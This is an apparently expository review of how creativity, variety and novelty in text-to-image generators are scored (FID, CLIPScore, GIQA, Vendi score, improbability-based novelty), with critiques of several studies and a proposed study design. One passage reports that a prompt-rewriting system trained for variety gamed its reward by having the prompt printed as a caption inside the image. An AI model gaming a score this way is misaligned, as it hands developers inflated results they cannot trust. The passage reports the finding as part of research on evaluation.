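Wang and colleagues used eight prompts, each combining two familiar things. Seven designers drew pictures for every prompt, with up to an hour for each. They could look up the separate things online, such as armchairs and avocados, but not existing combinations of them. DALL·E generated 32 images per prompt. Three more experienced designers then chose the five best images from each source for each prompt, mainly by how well they matched the prompt, which left 40 images by designers and 40 by DALL·E.

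Nineteen experts rated each picture without knowing who had made it. They scored it from 1 to 5 for novelty, feasibility and "combinational completeness", presumably how fully it united the two ingredients, and the average of the three was its creativity score. Wang and colleagues called this the Consensual Assessment Technique, although that technique normally gives judges no criteria.

Separately, 97 people guessed whether a human or a machine had made each picture. The researchers treated the share who answered "human" as a second measure of creativity.

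| Prompt (shortened) | Experts' rating: designers | Experts' rating: DALL·E | Judged human: designers | Judged human: DALL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagonal green clock | 3.46 | 3.29 | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Capybara made of voxels (small cubes) | 3.11 | 2.71 | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Stained glass with a blue strawberry | 3.59 | 2.99 | 63.2% | 44.3% |
| Snail made of harp | 3.26 | 3.44 | 62.7% | 42.1% |
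| Armchair in the shape of an avocado | 3.32 | 3.49 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Giraffe imitating a turtle | 2.94 | 2.61 | 48.9% | 46.6% |
| Cube made of porcupine | 3.14 | 2.46 | 49.2% | 27.0% |
| Emoji of a lovestruck cup of bubble tea | 3.25 | 3.41 | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The experts rated the designers' pictures higher for five prompts. The designers' pictures also passed for human more often than DALL·E's did for seven.

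### How the study measured agreement

The first measure, the coincident rate, is the share of the eight prompts for which the source people favoured also had the best automatic score. The clock prompt, for example, counted as agreement if people favoured the designers and the designers also scored best.

For the second, Wang and colleagues ordered the prompts by the designers' percentage lead over DALL·E, from the largest lead to the largest deficit. They did this once with the human ratings and once with the automatic score, and calculated:

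average rank variation = average of |place by people − place by score|

Identical rankings give 0, and random rankings average 2.625. A prompt's rank depends on the gap between the designers' images and DALL·E's, not on how creative the images were. The experts rated the designers' stained glass higher than the designers' porcupine cube, but the porcupine cube ranked first in the experts' order because DALL·E did so badly at it. Neither measure tests whether a score can identify the more creative of two individual images.

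The study compared people's judgments with FID, three uses of CLIP, the Inception Score and two versions of a score called GIQA. The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 confidently assigns each image to one category and the whole set covers many categories, so it is poorly suited to images of hybrid objects. If the network rated each of five avocado armchairs as equally likely to be a chair or a fruit, the set would get the lowest possible score, 1.

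| Automatic score | Coincident rate: experts | Coincident rate: human or machine | Rank variation: experts | Rank variation: human or machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| FID | 50% | 75% | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| CLIP, image and full prompt | 50% | 25% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| CLIP, image and names of the two ingredients | 37.5% | 62.5% | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| CLIP, image and photographs of the two ingredients | 62.5% | 87.5% | 1.75 | 2.5 |
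| GMM-GIQA | 75% | 100% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| KNN-GIQA | 62.5% | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last figure in the table is a correction. The paper gives 1.75, but the ranks it reports work out at 2.0.

Wang and colleagues concluded that GIQA agreed best with human judgments overall. They recommended it for assessing combinational creativity in machine-generated images when no experts are available or there are too many images to judge by hand. They advised against comparing images with text in CLIP for this purpose.

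These results are weaker than they look, because a rule that always favoured the designers, without examining any image, would have matched the experts for 62.5% of prompts and the other participants for 87.5%, the same as KNN-GIQA. GMM-GIQA did better than this rule on only one prompt, the bubble tea emoji. About 22% of all possible orders of the prompts are at least as close to the experts' order as the order from either version of GIQA.

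### GIQA measures likeness to photographs

Gu, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *GIQA*, wanted to score the quality of a single generated image, which FID can't do. Both versions in the 2023 test start from the Inception-v3 features of a large collection of real images. GMM-GIQA fits several overlapping Gaussians to these features, where FID fits only one, and scores a generated image by how probable it is under the mixture. KNN-GIQA finds the K real images nearest to it:

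KNN-GIQA = average of 1 / (distance to a real image)²

An image at a distance of 2 from all its neighbours scores 0.25, and one at a distance of 4 scores 0.0625. An exact copy of a real image would get an infinite score. A picture far from every photograph would score close to zero, whether it was original or a failure.

GMM-GIQA is reasonable for its original purpose of scoring image quality. Gu and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which had the better quality. GMM-GIQA agreed with their choices 76% of the time for faces, 85% for cats and 90% for street scenes. But these people weren't judging creativity. Wang and colleagues later used COCO photographs as the real images, with a GMM-GIQA setting that the earlier paper had chosen for faces. Gu and colleagues had warned that GMM-GIQA could fail if the real images were too complicated, which seems likely for a collection as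 mixed as COCO.

GIQA, as a fidelity measure, might agree with the experts for a legitimate reason. The prompts had already supplied the inventive idea, so the designers and DALL·E differed mostly in how well they carried it out. Two of the experts' three criteria, feasibility and completeness, also seem closer to execution than to novelty. That agreement wouldn't justify using GIQA to choose between an avocado armchair and an ordinary one, because the ordinary armchair would probably get the higher score.

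### Why FID and CLIP favoured different sources

The designers' images had a better (lower) FID than DALL·E's, 227.0 compared with 288.2, when measured against photographs of the separate objects named in the prompts, such as armchairs and avocados. But DALL·E's images matched the full prompts better according to CLIP, with an average cosine similarity of 0.340, compared with 0.323 for the designers' images.

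The designers had the better FID and also received higher average ratings from the experts (about 3.26 against 3.05), but I wouldn't rely on this agreement as evidence against the charge that FID rewards typicality. The designers were free to look up each ingredient online, and the researchers collected reference photographs online too, so the designers may have worked from similar pictures. Their low FID would then partly reflect that they had drawn recognisable armchairs and avocados.

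The FIDs for separate prompts are even weaker evidence, because each used only five images from each source. Five images can vary around their mean in at most four independent directions, so the estimated covariance is zero in the other 2,044, however much the artist's or generator's images would vary in a larger sample. For the avocado armchairs, the FID was 284.3 for the designers and 360.8 for DALL·E, but nobody can tell how much of that gap would remain with thousands of images.

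A different problem with CLIP's result is that DALL·E's pictures had probably already been selected for high CLIP scores, while the designers' pictures had not. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) showed 32 images for each prompt in its online demonstration, chosen from 512 by ranking them with CLIP. Wang and colleagues probably took their images from this demonstration, since they also had 32 per prompt, used prompts from DALL·E's presentation, and remarked that the machine had selected the images itself.

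### Looking human-made is not the same as being creative

People can easily recognise a dull pencil sketch as human work and still mistake a brilliant picture for a machine's. Wang and colleagues found that some of the designers' pictures had such obvious hand-drawn marks that most people recognised them immediately, even if the design was poor. They removed these pictures for the clock and the stained glass. This lowered the share of the designers' clocks judged to be human-made from 59.8% to 40.5%, and moved the clock from second to sixth among the prompts. GMM-GIQA's perfect coincident rate measured its agreement with these judgements of whether a picture was human-made.

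The experts' ratings are a better benchmark, but the study doesn't establish how closely the nineteen experts agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues report a reliability of 0.698, close to the usual threshold of .70, but they calculated it across the three criteria, so it measures how closely the ratings for novelty, feasibility and completeness were related. They also averaged the criteria, so a practical but unoriginal picture could score as well as an original but impractical one.

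### Originality ratings for 26 generators

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) collected originality ratings on a larger scale for *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They tested 26 generators on prompts for logos, magazine covers and web pages, and on prompts an artist had written for DALL·E 2. At least five crowdworkers rated each image from 1 to 5 for how original it was, "given it was created with the description". With this wording, the crowdworkers were judging what the generator added to the prompt, which CLIPScore doesn't reward.

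The study reports each generator's win rate, the probability that it beats another generator chosen at random. Openjourney had the highest win rate for originality, 86%, followed by Dreamlike Diffusion with 82%. Both are versions of Stable Diffusion with extra training on art images.

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between CLIPScore and human ratings of prompt match, and of 0.59 between FID and human ratings of photorealism. They did not report how either score correlated with originality. Their only automatic measure of originality was a watermark detector, which can reveal a copyright problem but not whether a logo is inventive.

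The published win rates do allow a comparison between the human ratings. Across the 26 generators, the correlations with rated originality are:

| Other human rating | Correlation with originality |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.91 |
| Prompt match | 0.08 |
| Photorealism | −0.25 |

People's ratings of prompt match and photorealism, the qualities that CLIPScore and FID are supposed to track, are poor predictors of which generators they find original. minDALL-E is an extreme case, with a win rate of 76% for originality but only 15% for prompt match. These figures can't replace the missing correlations between the automatic scores and human ratings of creativity, because an automatic score can differ from the human rating it is meant to approximate.

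The correlation of 0.91 raises doubt about the originality ratings. The crowdworkers may have called an image original mainly because they liked it, which is why the Consensual Assessment Technique can include separate ratings of aesthetic appeal. The results also differ suspiciously between similar models, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 winning 64% of its comparisons for originality and version 1.5 only 31%. Lee and colleagues expected crowdworkers to disagree more about originality and aesthetics than about photorealism, and did not draw strong conclusions from those ratings.

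The images and ratings are public, so anyone could calculate whether CLIPScore predicts originality among images made from the same prompt. A useful FID would be harder to calculate because someone would first have to choose a suitable reference set for the logos and magazine covers.

### Related studies since then

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study correlating FID or CLIPScore with ratings of creativity, though it could have missed one. Several studies come close.

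Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2024), in *CAP*, proposed a creativity score for advertisements that uses similarity in CLIP in the opposite way to CLIPScore:

creativity = match to the advertisement's message / (average CLIP similarity to the objects named + 0.01)

If two images both match the message at 0.6, one with a similarity of 0.30 to the named objects scores about 1.9 and one with a similarity of 0.20 scores about 2.9, so the less literal image scores higher, provided it still conveys the message. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this score's agreement with human judgments of creativity was 0.50 higher than that of a language model asked to rate a description of the image. Aghazadeh and Kovashka compared CLIPScore with people only on whether an advertisement conveyed its message, so their results don't show how CLIPScore relates to creativity. They also tried FID but dropped it because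 it ranked FLUX below SDXL, an older generator. That ranking is a reason to doubt FID, but a newer model isn't necessarily more creative.

*Simple Lines, Big Ideas* (2025) trained versions of CLIP on people's creativity ratings of drawings, using the phrases "a photo of good creativity" and "a photo of bad creativity". Ordinary CLIPScore is not trained on creativity ratings, so good predictions from the trained models would not be evidence that it agrees with human ratings.

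*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) combined people's ratings of pictures for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity into one creativity score. Visual artists' pictures scored highest, followed by non-artists' pictures and pictures generated from human ideas, which scored about the same. Pictures generated with less human guidance scored lowest. A researcher could test whether CLIPScore or FID reproduces that order.

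Other studies have compared the scores with human judgments closer to the scores' intended uses, and agreement is often only moderate. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP similarity with people's ratings of how well generated artworks followed their prompts. The correlation was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between one person's ratings and another's. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of how image models depict different cultures, people's ratings of quality fell by 44.2% on average over repeated edits, while the average CLIPScore rose slightly. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that the generator CogView2 ranked first by FID but third in people's ratings of fidelity. Lu and colleagues asked people which of two sets better matched the variety of a reference set, and the answers had a correlation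 of 0.50 with FID and 0.49 with CLIPScore.

### A study that would settle the matter

A better study could use about 40 generators and 50 open-ended prompts, such as "a chair" or "loneliness". Each generator would make 1,000 images per prompt, and its FID would be calculated from all 50,000. The researchers would then randomly pick two images per prompt from each generator, 4,000 in total, and have ten judges who know illustration or design rate each one. Collecting the resulting 40,000 ratings per question is feasible, since Stein and colleagues collected more than 207,000 answers about realism.

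The judges would rate each image's overall creativity under the Consensual Assessment Technique, without knowing which generator had made it. They would rate novelty, technical quality, aesthetic appeal and prompt match separately. The researchers would report how closely the judges agreed, since no automatic score can be expected to predict ratings that are mostly noise.

CLIPScore and FID would need different analyses. For CLIPScore, the researchers would compare the 80 rated images for each prompt with one another, because scores for "a chair" and "loneliness" may differ for reasons unrelated to the images. FID gives only one number per generator, so they would have 40 points to correlate with average creativity. If the correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70. A study with eight generators would be of little use. The researchers should also calculate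 FID with at least two reference sets, one of photographs and one of artworks.

A positive correlation wouldn't be enough, because malformed images may get both a bad FID and low ratings for creativity. Suppose that, after reversing FID so that higher is better, it correlates 0.5 with creativity and 0.6 with technical quality, and that technical quality correlates 0.7 with creativity. The correlation between FID and creativity among generators of equal technical quality is then:

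(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.14

Most of the apparent agreement would have come from technical quality.

The researchers would also need an experiment to test whether FID and CLIPScore favour typical and literal images. They could have the same generators make ordinary and inventive versions of the same subjects, then use the judges' ratings to select sets that differ in creativity but not in technical quality or variety. Consistently worse scores for the inventive sets would support the claim of bias. If the scores hardly changed, FID and CLIPScore would be uninformative about creativity but not biased against it. The experiment should also include odd but pointless images. If a score is about the same for these as for the inventive ones, it isn't measuring creativity, even if both differ from the ordinary images.

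## Scoring the variety of a set of images

An illustrator who asks a generator for four pictures usually wants them to differ. CLIPScore doesn't measure whether they do, and FID combines a lack of variety with every other difference from the reference set in a single number. Recall and coverage measure variety separately, but they still need a new reference set for each new subject. Other scores need no reference set because they compare the generated images only with each other.

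### The Vendi score

The best-known score for the variety of a set of images is the Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022). It is the effective number of different images in the set. The idea comes from ecologists, who describe the diversity of a forest by its effective number of species. A forest with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, has an effective number close to 1.

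To calculate it for n images, make a table of the similarity between every pair, from 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The similarity is usually the cosine between two embeddings. Divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues, which are n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. If the set consists of groups of identical copies, and the groups are unrelated to each other, each non-zero eigenvalue is simply one group's share of the set. Writing λ for an eigenvalue:

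Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

For two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum of λ log λ is −log 2, since 0 log 0 counts as 0, and exp(log 2) is 2. Other sets of four images work out as follows:

| Four images | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three copies and one unrelated image | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
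| Four copies | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.9 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 1.42 |

The average similarity between pairs of images is a simpler measure than the Vendi score, but it misses some kinds of variety. Suppose two images have a similarity of 1 if they share both object and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One set contains two red chairs and two blue tables. Another contains a red chair, a blue chair, a red table and a blue table. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, counting each image's similarity to itself, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second, which has no duplicates.

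The Vendi score can rank generators quite differently from FID. Friedman and Dieng compared three generators trained on photographs of cats, using Inception-v3 features for both scores. The generator with the best FID (5.57) had the lowest Vendi score (13.09), and the one with the worst FID (10.69) had the highest (14.91). The training photographs had a Vendi score of 15.12, and no generator scored as high as its training images on any of the four collections in the comparison.

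*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score with a setting called the order, which controls how much rare images count. The original score has order 1. For three copies of one image and one unrelated image, an order of 0.1 gives 1.97, which counts the unrelated image almost fully, while an infinite order gives 1.33. The paper recommends low orders for measuring variety and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

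### How the choice of network changes what counts as varied

Ibarrola and Grace, in *Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation*, a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Computational Creativity, measured variety as entropy. Like FID, their measure treats the embeddings as Gaussian. It finds the directions in which the images vary most and adds up the logarithms of the variances:

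truncated entropy = (k / 2) × log(2πe) + ½ × sum of log(variance) over the k most varied directions

The full entropy would use every direction, but with 30 images most of Inception's 2,048 directions have a variance of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Ibarrola and Grace therefore kept the 20 with the largest variance. Unlike a Vendi score, the result isn't a number of images. If every image moved twice as far from the average, the entropy would rise by 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, regardless of its starting value.

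They calculated the entropy with Inception-v3 and with CLIP, and tested both on sets of images expected to differ in variety. For a canoe, GPT-3.5 listed 45 plausible places, 45 absurd places, and 45 styles for depicting it on a serene lake. Stable Diffusion generated images for all of these, along with two control sets that repeated the lake prompt with small or large changes to the starting noise. They did the same for a car, a dog, a coffee mug and a pigeon.

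Both versions gave the lowest entropy to the control set with small changes and the highest to the set of absurd places. The set of styles was about as varied as the absurd places with Inception but clearly less varied with CLIP, presumably because painting a canoe on a lake in watercolour doesn't change what the image shows. Both results are valid. Someone choosing a style for a book would probably want the Inception version, while someone looking for a scene would want the CLIP version.

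The absurd places scored highest because they differed from each other. Forty-five pictures of a canoe in the same lecture hall would have had low entropy, even though a lecture hall is an absurd place for a canoe.

Ibarrola and Grace hadn't yet compared their measure with people's judgments. *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (2026), a benchmark for illustrated summaries, scores the pictures with a related CLIP entropy and says that this measure still needs to be validated against human perception.

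A network can also miss differences that are obvious to people. In an experiment in *Scendi Score* (2024), researchers printed the words "cassette player" over photographs from ten ImageNet categories. Adding categories raised the ordinary Vendi score much less than it should have, because CLIP responded to the words instead of the objects behind them. In *GeoDiv* (2026), the Vendi score correlated moderately with variety in the main object's appearance but weakly with variety in the background.

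### People need to know what should vary

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena et al., 2025) checked the Vendi score against human judgments. A pilot first tested how to phrase the question. Annotators compared two sets of images that the researchers had built to differ in a particular attribute, such as the material of a chair. When the question named the attribute, annotators chose the expected answer 82.5% of the time for sets of four. When asked only which set was more diverse, they did so 30% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Because they couldn't know which attribute the researchers had in mind, they may have been judging a different one accurately, so the result doesn't show that people can't see variety.

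For sets of eight images, accuracy was 53.3% with only the attribute named. It rose to 77.9% when annotators first counted how many versions of the attribute each set contained.

The main study used this counting method to compare five generators and collected 24,591 annotations, including the pilots. Excluding ties, the Vendi score matched people's judgments of which set was more varied about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match rate rose to about 80% when people's counts for the two sets differed by more than four, as they did in about a quarter of the data. Inception features worked well for identifying generators that kept repeating nearly the same picture, but worked badly on the pilot sets, where the background might change while the attribute stayed the same.

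Users of image generators disagree about what should vary between images. In a study by Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), *T-DIG*, participants wanted different kinds of variety for a prompt about people at a table with laptops and books. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. Khanuja and colleagues built a system that rewrites a prompt in four ways to vary whatever the user names. They measured the variety of the resulting images with a Vendi score based on a network that compares images on an attribute described in words.

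Without the system, current generators produce images with little variety. On prompts from 58 users, sets of four Qwen-Image pictures had an average Vendi score of about 1.6 with DINOv2 features, and 1.4 in the respect the user cared about. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 2.0 and 1.6. General variety is also a poor substitute for the kind the user requested. A rival method, CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding, raised Qwen-Image's general score to 2.6 with one network, compared with 2.4 for the new system. But the new system scored higher in the requested respect, at 2.1 compared with 1.9 for CADS.

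### A benchmark for value, novelty and surprise

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation from a Creativity Perspective*, tried to measure creativity more fully, with one score for each part of Boden's definition. (The study is separate from those of similes and avocado armchairs, which also had lead authors named Wang.) A model makes six images for each prompt, and the scores are:

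value = average VQAScore of the generated images

"novelty" = 1 − (average similarity of two generated images) × (1 − c)

surprise = 1 − (average similarity of a generated image to its closest reference image) × (1 − d)

The similarities are cosines between DINOv2 embeddings. The number c is the average CLIP similarity between the generated images and the prompt, and d is the same average with the reference images included.

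The names of these scores overstate what they measure. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, which is only one reason an image might be valuable. The "novelty" score compares a model's images only with each other, so it measures variety. Six identical images of a chair woven from frozen smoke would score low, even though the chair is unusual. The surprise score is an image's distance from the nearest of six ordinary photographs. This is closer to the usual meaning of novelty, but it doesn't directly measure what viewers expect.

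The factors involving c and d can raise a set's score when its images match the prompt better, even if they are no more varied. All the images for a prompt should show what it describes, so Wang and colleagues wanted to compare only the rest of their content. They treated CLIP similarity as the share of an image that the prompt accounts for and reduced the similarities between images accordingly. But a cosine of 0.26 doesn't mean that the prompt accounts for 26% of the image. Suppose two sets both have an average internal similarity of 0.6. If c is 0.25 for the first set, its "novelty" is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.55. If c is 0.30 for the second, its "novelty" is 0.58. For six identical images, "novelty" equals c. Wang and colleagues list this use of CLIP among the limitations of their work and say a more precise approach is needed.

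To make the benchmark's 384 prompts, the researchers sorted COCO captions into clusters, picked a caption from each, and found the five most similar captions in the same cluster. A language model then wrote one prompt that covered all six, such as "Two bears in a natural setting", and the six matching photographs became the reference images.

### How they checked the scores

The first check used 100 prompts from another benchmark. A language model enriched each prompt with extra details or a new setting, and the generator FLUX made sets of six images, using either the original prompt alone or two, three or six enriched versions. "Novelty" rose with the number of prompts used, as it should if it measures variety. Surprise, measured this time against two images made from the original prompt, was higher for all the enriched sets. This confirms that the scores respond to large differences between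 images, but those differences came from the prompts, and nobody judged whether the enriched images were more creative.

In the second check, four people ranked three versions of Stable Diffusion on 50 samples, using the paper's definitions of novelty and surprise. The "novelty" score put pairs of models in the same order as people did 71% of the time, and the surprise score did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The surprise score also matched the "novelty" score 61% of the time, as often as it matched people's surprise rankings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the surprise score did worse because six reference images are too few.

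### Newer versions followed prompts better but varied less

The benchmark's most interesting result is what happened as Stable Diffusion was updated:

| Model | Value | "Novelty" (variety) | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.786 | 0.579 | 0.623 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 0.828 | 0.498 | 0.604 |
| Kolors | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.628 |
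| CogView4 | 0.804 | 0.472 | 0.644 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.816 | 0.439 | 0.614 |
| BLIP3o 4B | 0.832 | 0.400 | 0.602 |

From version 1.4 to version 3 medium, value rose while variety fell by 14% and surprise by 3%. When the prompt was a vehicle on a road, version 1.4's images differed in colour, viewpoint and composition, while version 3 medium's showed much the same car from the same angle. The fall in variety is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeating the test of version 1.4 with new random seeds changed its score by only 0.006. The flaw in the formula probably didn't cause the fall either. If the newer model also matched its prompts better according to CLIP, the flaw would have raised its "novelty" and hidden part of the loss.

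The trend in surprise is less consistent. The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL was not statistically significant, and two models from other developers, Kolors and CogView4, scored higher than version 1.4 on value and surprise even though their images varied much less. CogView4's images were the least like the reference photographs but quite like each other, so lower variety doesn't have to mean lower surprise.

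Newer models are sometimes more varied than older ones. In the human comparisons by Albuquerque and colleagues, people judged images from Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 more varied than those from the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2. They compared one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of an apple, so the study may have measured a different kind of variety.

### What may have caused the decline

The benchmark can't show whether variety fell because developers pursued better FIDs and CLIPScores. The developers of Stable Diffusion changed the size and design of the network between versions. Wang and colleagues ran each model at its own default settings and didn't train two copies of one model, one with pressure to improve a score and one without.

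Training data is one rival explanation. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how far a generator whose training images they knew favoured some attributes over others when the prompt didn't mention them. For example, it drew mostly ceramic bowls and few wooden ones. Across all the objects and attributes, the correlation between these preferences and the imbalances in the training images was 0.85.

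Teotia and colleagues also found that a model that varies little by default may still vary on request. Generators that nearly always drew a wooden table, for example, could draw a glass one if asked. The smallest of their four generators, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the most balanced attributes for plain prompts, scoring 0.815 against 0.799 for a model with 8.1 billion. But the larger model was better at producing an attribute when the prompt named it (0.374 against 0.299). A benchmark that repeats one plain prompt six times does not measure this ability.

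Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide controlled evidence that optimising a score can reduce variety, though the score was neither FID nor CLIPScore. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, they started with one model, FLUX.1 dev, and applied several training methods meant to raise HPS-v2.1, a score that predicts which images people prefer. They then tested the resulting models on 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, styles, layouts and tones.

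| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Style coverage | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, no extra training | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Trained with the paper's own method | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO raised the preference score most but lost about three quarters of the style coverage. It also drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. Since every model started from the same FLUX model, the training must have caused the loss. But the paper's own method, which corrects for biases in the preference score, improved both that score and variety, so the loss isn't inevitable. Adding a CLIP score to HPS-v2.1 as a training target reduced Flow-GRPO's loss of variety, probably because these prompts explicitly specified the variety, so a model that followed them more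 closely would vary its images more.

### Why variety isn't enough

Variety is useful to someone looking for ideas. Suppose one in twenty of a generator's poster ideas is good. Four independent ideas give a designer about a 19% chance of seeing at least one good one, while four copies of the same idea give a 5% chance. Ibarrola and Grace make a similar argument about search engines, where a first page of results that are all alike is useless if the first result is wrong.

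The benefit of variety depends on some of the ideas being good, which a variety score doesn't measure. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score, and recommend using a quality measure alongside it. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's guidance scale from 7.5 to 1. "Novelty" rose from 0.579 to 0.780 and surprise from 0.623 to 0.775, higher than for any model in their benchmark, but value fell from 0.786 to 0.571 because many pictures had little to do with their prompts. Lowering the scale only to 5 raised "novelty" to 0.603 and reduced value by less than 0.01.

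Khanuja and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained their prompt-rewriting system only to increase variety. Its normalised Vendi score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.333 to 0.617, while the average VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228. Penalties for poor prompt match and long prompts restored most of the VQAScore, but the system then exploited the scoring in another way, by asking for the original prompt to appear as a caption inside the picture. They had to add a penalty based on human preferences to stop this.

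Even a sound combination of variety and prompt match wouldn't identify creative images, since a furniture catalogue would score well on both for the prompt "a chair". A single picture always has a Vendi score of 1, however striking or dull it is.

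## Scoring the novelty of a single image

To score the novelty of a single image, you have to compare it with others. Researchers have compared images with a generator's usual output, familiar kinds of object and existing photographs, and "novel" means something different in each case.

### Novelty as improbability

Song and Elgammal, who criticise FID for favouring typical images, define a novel image as an improbable one. They use Kandinsky 2.1, a text-to-image model with two stages. The first stage turns a prompt into a CLIP image embedding, and the second turns that embedding into a picture, so they can sample thousands of embeddings without drawing anything. Their calculation has four steps:

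1. Run the first stage 5,000 times on a prompt such as "Professional high-quality photo of a vehicle". This takes less than a minute and gives 5,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each.
2. Keep only the 50 directions in which the embeddings vary most, which retain more than 95% of the variance.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the shortened embeddings.
4. Score any new image by how improbable it is under that Gaussian:

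novelty = −log P(image)

For a single Gaussian feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, −log P is x²/2 plus a constant. An image one standard deviation from the mean scores 0.5 nats above the minimum (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), and an image three standard deviations away scores 4.5 nats above it. The difference of 4 nats means that the second image's probability density is about 55 times lower.

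The contributions of independent features add up, so with 50 of them, ordinary images score about 25 nats above the minimum, give or take 5. Moving an image from one standard deviation from the mean to three on a single feature adds only 4 nats, which is less than the normal variation among ordinary images. An image has to be unusual in several features, or extreme in one, to stand out.

FID uses the same kind of Gaussian model, but it gets worse as images move away from what is usual, whereas the novelty score rises. Reversing the direction doesn't fix the model's weaknesses. Suppose half of Kandinsky's vehicles are cars, at −1 on some feature, and half are boats, at +1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ordinary car scores 0.5 nats above the minimum. A hybrid of car and boat that falls halfway between them, at 0, gets the minimum score. It is therefore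 rated the most typical vehicle, although it is the only one that combines two familiar things in a new way.

Song and Elgammal also tried kernel density estimation, a more flexible method that can represent separate clusters. It was reliable only with far fewer than 50 directions, and using so few would have discarded too much of the variation.

The method can also miss novelty because it keeps only the 50 directions along which ordinary vehicles differ from each other. A new vehicle that differs from them only in the directions left out scores no higher than an ordinary one.

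### Ratings that rose and then collapsed

Song and Elgammal use this score mainly as a training target. They adjust the model's embedding of a word such as "vehicle", along with a small set of added weights, so that the images become less and less probable. In one experiment they switched off all their safeguards, generated images of aliens from five random seeds, and asked people to rate the images' creativity from 0 to 5. The survey gave the model's usual alien as an example of a 1 ("boring"). As training went on, the ratings rose to around 3 ("interesting") and then 4 ("very interesting"), before falling to 0.

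They interpret this pattern as a Wundt curve. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that novelty, complexity and ambiguity give a stimulus "arousal potential", a capacity to excite whoever perceives it. Too little bores people, a moderate amount pleases them, and too much puts them off, so pleasure plotted against arousal potential forms an upside-down U.

The experiment supports the curve less strongly than it appears to. A rating of 0 meant that the picture no longer belonged to its category, so the collapse shows that the model had stopped drawing aliens, not that people found its aliens too novel. The graph also plots the ratings against training time instead of −log P, and covers only one subject. Song and Elgammal report no correlation between the score and people's ratings of individual pictures.

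Psychologists haven't consistently found the curve either. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) studied complexity, another of Berlyne's sources of arousal. In it, 206 women rated photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of the same photographs, and paintings. Complexity had no significant relation to how beautiful, pleasant or likeable they found the photographs and cartoons. After the researchers allowed for familiarity, the women rated more complex paintings as slightly more beautiful (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly less pleasant (−0.16). An upside-down U appeared only in a second experiment, with music, and only for beauty. *Examining Complexity across Domains* describes evidence for the curve and considerable evidence against it. A developer therefore can't assume some fixed amount of novelty will please people most.

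### Clothes that were far from the training images

*DeSIGN* (Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of fashion images, has better data on novelty. The researchers trained 21 versions of several GANs on 4,157 photographs of clothes. Most versions were also trained to make clothes that a classifier couldn't easily assign to a known shape or texture. The researchers measured novelty as the average distance from a generated image to its ten nearest training images, and five people rated each image.

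People least liked the two versions whose images were farthest from the training images, giving them average ratings of 3.22 and 3.20 out of 5. The version they liked most, at 3.78, had a middling distance. Sbai and colleagues see a Wundt curve in these results too, but warn that a large distance can mean either a creative design or a botched one. Botched images seem the likelier explanation here, because the version with the greatest distance was the plain GAN, which had no incentive to be original, and people rated its shapes the least novel.

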